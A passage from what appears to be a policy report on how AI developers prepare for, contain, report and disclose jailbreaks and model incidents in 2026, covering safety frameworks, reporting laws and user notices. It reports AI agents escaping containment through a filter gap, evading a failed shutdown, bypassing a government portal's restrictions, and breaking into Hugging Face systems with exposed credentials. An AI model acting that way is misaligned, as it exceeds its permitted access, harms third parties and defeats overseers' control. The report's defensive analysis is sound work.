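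Commercial pressure pushes the other way. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards. Anthropic announced the looser cybersecurity rules together with a price cut, while many people expected it to file for a stock-market listing. It had tested the new cybersecurity safeguards extensively before release, and the commercial pressure doesn't mean it loosened the rules too early. Pressure from customers is also useful, since it may be the main reason excessive blocks get removed. It becomes dangerous when it leads a company to change the condition for removing a block instead of working harder to meet it.

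In the factory case, suppose that on 17 May, two weeks before the repair is due, a large customer threatens to leave. The retrained classifier has just let through 6 of 300 variants, so the true failure rate could be almost 4%, and the agreed condition was that none get through. The company could check the identities and security of that customer's engineers, give them trusted access the same week, and keep the block for everyone else until the classifier passes, though the product manager will be tempted to call the result close enough and restore access for everyone.

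## Preparing for an emergency and reporting it

The company in the factory example could block a subject on the first day only because somebody had read the researcher's report, had the authority to act on it and had an older model ready. A developer without these loses hours or weeks before it can start on a repair. For that reason, O'Brien and colleagues make preparation the first step in their process. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to arrange each of these once an emergency has begun.

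### What has to exist beforehand

| What to have ready | Likely delay without it |
|---|---|
| A channel for reports that someone watches at all hours | A report sent at 6 pm on Friday waits until 9 am on Monday, which is 63 hours |
| A named person on duty who may cut access, and a deputy | Hours, while staff look for somebody senior enough |
| An older model, already tested on the harmful task and at full load | Days of testing, on top of the day or so that the switch itself can take |
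| Verified information about users, which allows a partial cut | Days or weeks; approved American users of Claude Mythos 5 waited 14 days in June |
| Rehearsals | However long it takes to work around whatever turns out to be broken |

OpenAI discovered a fault in its emergency process during a real incident on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a gap in its network filter. The agent was an internal research model with no outside users, but staff had to detect the problem, decide how to respond and stop the model, as they would with a released one. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timings. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half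 hours until someone stopped it by hand.

About 150 of those 168 minutes passed after someone had seen the alert. A working switch would have saved nearly all of that time, while detecting the problem twice as fast would have saved seven or eight minutes. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the fault if staff had pressed the real switch instead of just talking through the steps.

OpenAI now has a central stop for research work, which it calls the Control Room. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The stop acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. If the Control Room goes down, the models stop too. That is a good rule for research, but on a public service it would turn every fault in the control system into an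 outage. A developer might prefer to send customers' requests to the older model when the control system fails.

The engineer on duty needs to know that they won't be blamed for a false alarm, or they will wait for a second opinion before acting. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This suits launch decisions, which can wait for a meeting. In an emergency at 3 am on a Sunday, it would be better to let one engineer cut access to a feature and have the advisory group review the decision on Monday.

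User verification is the hardest of these to prepare, because the developer doesn't know in advance which group it will have to exclude. In June the exclusion depended on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check. Next time it might depend on a user's employer or profession. Collecting all of this from everyone would be intrusive and create a target for thieves. Trusted-access programmes already have the most useful part, a list of organisations that could keep working while everyone else waits.

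A realistic rehearsal could start with an invented jailbreak report, sent through the public form on a Saturday night. Managers then time how long it takes for a person to read it, for someone to decide what to do, and for a test account to get the fallback model's answers in every product. They should also time the return to the original model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets, employees, regulators and the press among the sources of warnings, so some rehearsals should begin with a support ticket that nobody has marked as urgent.

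### What three developers promise

Developers' safety frameworks mostly cover what happens before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them as they stood in December 2025. Nine of them set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, but these conditions don't help much once people are using the model.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the one in METR's comparison, covered what Anthropic would do if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. Anthropic would "act promptly" to reduce the risk, though the policy didn't specify a number of days. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that relies more on regular public risk reports.

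Anthropic made its most concrete promises about released models on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Claude Fable 5. It set up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and opened a programme for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts", then share the new safeguards for testing. It will also show the government its reports on attackers before publishing them, and take part in a clearinghouse for software flaws set up under an executive order of 2 June.

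These commitments would probably have made it clearer when Amazon's report reached Anthropic and what was in it. But "quickly" could mean an hour or a fortnight, and Anthropic didn't define "significant". It could define both terms by promising, for instance, to notify the government within 24 hours when a jailbreak is rated CJS-3 or above on Anthropic's own severity scale.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). It keeps a separate response plan for AI safety incidents, under which teams rate an incident's severity, contain it, find the root cause and work on longer-term solutions. It promises to report to the authorities "within the required deadlines", meaning the legal ones, but sets no deadlines for containment or repair.

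OpenAI is also rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework*, a plan Axios reported on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate the company's Astra model as "Critical" for hacking ability. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" to set down its newer practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains those practices but doesn't replace the *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published.

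*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted in September for telling the public when its models misbehave. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI will publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline. Employees who are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

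The slow track is the weak point because it generally applies to complex cases involving third parties, who most urgently need to know. OpenAI can warn them privately before it publishes anything, but it hasn't always done so quickly. One of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and Australian authorities didn't hear about it until September.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0 in METR's comparison) has the least on preparing for and reporting emergencies. The company reviews its safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, before and after release, and may update the safeguards. If a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company will "aim to share" information with governments.

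| Developer | Deadline for a first measure | Deadline for a lasting fix | Deadline for telling anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Immediately", but only for the most severe jailbreaks and after confirming severity | None | None |
| OpenAI | None | None | 6 or 12 business days for simpler cases of model misbehaviour, otherwise whatever the law requires |
| Google DeepMind | None | None | None |

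Some of this vagueness has a legal reason. California requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer whose framework promised to fix every serious jailbreak within two days could break the law by missing that deadline, so it is legally safer to put exact numbers in a blog post. But a developer could still make a modest commitment, such as taking some first measure within 24 hours of reproducing a serious report and explaining publicly whenever it misses that target.

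### When the law requires a report

The California law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Critical safety incidents come in four kinds:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
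- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been hurt. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

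New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. After amendments in early 2026, it covers much the same incidents as the California law.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm, such as damage to health or property. The Code also allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

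| Rules | Deadline | Must the developer report a new capability that has caused no harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No, unless the model deceived its developer as described above |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No, with much the same exception |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Not as an incident, but the developer may have to update its report on the model |

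Signatories to the EU's Code give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why each model's risks are acceptable. If a discovery seriously undermines that justification, they have to update the report. Discovering that a model can design viruses would surely qualify. This duty fits an emergency best, but it has no fixed deadline, because the Code asks for the update only within a "reasonable" time.

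In the factory case, if the company finds from its logs that nobody has used the jailbreak, it doesn't have to file an incident report with anyone, though it may have to update its Model Report. If an attacker had instead used the model's code to disable a shut-off at a plant in Germany, and one worker had died, the EU would require a report within ten days. California would probably not require one, because nobody stole the weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

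None of these rules would have required Anthropic to report the jailbreak that Amazon found in June, because it had harmed nobody. Anthropic's promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks therefore goes further than the law, even though it sets no deadline.

One argument for keeping discoveries that have caused no harm out of the incident rules is that testers find jailbreaks all the time, and an office that received every one would struggle to notice the few that mattered. A threshold based on severity would solve most of that problem. Because the present threshold is harm, officials may learn about a capability only after someone has used it.

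Reporting deadlines that run from when a developer becomes aware of an incident also give more time to developers that investigate slowly. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that it immediately started working with Hugging Face and "disclosed publicly the very next day", which was 21 July. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had been treating trouble with an internal service the models had misused as a security incident since 5 July. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI took two weeks to connect that trouble with Hugging Face. A deadline could then run either from 5 July or from when OpenAI made the connection.

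OpenAI handled another case, the "wiki incident", as a research finding and didn't disclose it promptly. It argued that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU Code. The objection is only partly right, because the Code's reporting deadlines cover breaches and harm. OpenAI is mostly right that there was no clear standard for reporting a model that misbehaves without hurting anyone.

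### Deciding what to publish

A developer can reveal that a danger exists without revealing what it affects, how to trigger it or how the patch works. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide together how much to reveal on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

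They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies restricted access to the findings and announced that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also moved up their own deadline for adopting the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

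Withholding the methods seems right. Anthropic can change a classifier for every user in minutes, but nobody can replace the encryption in the world's banks, phones and power stations that quickly, so attackers could use a published method for a long time.

Keeping the algorithms' names secret is harder to judge. Publishing them would tell attackers where to look, but without them a bank can't tell which of its systems to replace first, and people guess. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the public had to learn from the Financial Times that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Outside confirmation helps a little. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record. A developer announcing a serious jailbreak could ask AISI or CAISI to confirm it,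 so that the public doesn't have to take the company's word for a danger it can't inspect.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that discoveries like these call for careful disclosure but not slower research, since no one can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

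The announcement supports Goldwasser. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too, although the two didn't say whether they had found the same ones. A pause might still help if it kept the methods among fewer people while the most important systems switched over. It would work only until someone else caught up, and the agency can't know how long that would take.

When someone jailbreaks a hosted model, the developer can usually fix the problem first and then publish much more about it. The report could include the severity rating, the dates, the subject affected and the results of tests on variants. The developer should hold back the prompts until other developers have tried them on their own models, because the same wording may work on those too. For an open-weight model, the prompts will stay useful to attackers indefinitely, so publishing them is much harder to justify.

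The developer can publish a first notice before it knows everything. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings about Hugging Face on 21 July and added dated updates a week later. The first version mentioned a previously unknown flaw in software it didn't name. After reporting the flaw to the software's maker, OpenAI updated the notice to identify the software as Artifactory and added that the models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services. OpenAI also named METR and Redwood Research as the outside groups assessing the models' behaviour, and linked to full findings on 26 August. The dated updates showed readers what had changed and when, which makes an incomplete first notice easier to accept.

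OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. OpenAI's procedure for disclosing its own models' misbehaviour came a year later.

### Telling users what changed

Users need less detail than investigators, but they need it on the day of the patch. In the factory case, control engineers would need to know on 1 March that an older model now answers all questions about industrial controllers, that the company will review the block by 3 March, and how to report a harmless question that gets a poor answer. The company's notice doesn't have to mention maintenance manuals, and mentioning them would reveal the jailbreak.

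Anthropic did a fair part of this with Fable 5 in July. It warned that more coding requests would be wrongly flagged, and it notifies users whenever Opus 4.8 answers instead, which it did not do with June's hidden safeguard. Even a rough estimate of the increase in false positives, based on its own tests, would have helped companies decide whether to move their debugging work elsewhere temporarily.

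Software that calls a model needs a signal it can act on. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, describes an error code that the service returns when it blocks a request because the model appears to be misbehaving. The customer's program should then stop sending actions for that conversation, keep the records and not retry automatically. The error can arrive after part of the answer has come through, and a program that checks only at the start will then miss it. OpenAI warns that setting up an alert doesn't switch on automatic stopping. A customer who assumes it does could repeat OpenAI's experience in September, when the alarm was raised promptly but the agent kept running.

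Customers also need to know when a patch takes effect, even if it never blocks their requests. A new classifier or system prompt can change how a service behaves while the model keeps the same name, so a hospital that validated the model in May might be using a service that behaves differently in July. Developers could give the whole service, including its classifiers and fallback model, a version number that changes with every patch. The hospital would then know when to run its tests again.
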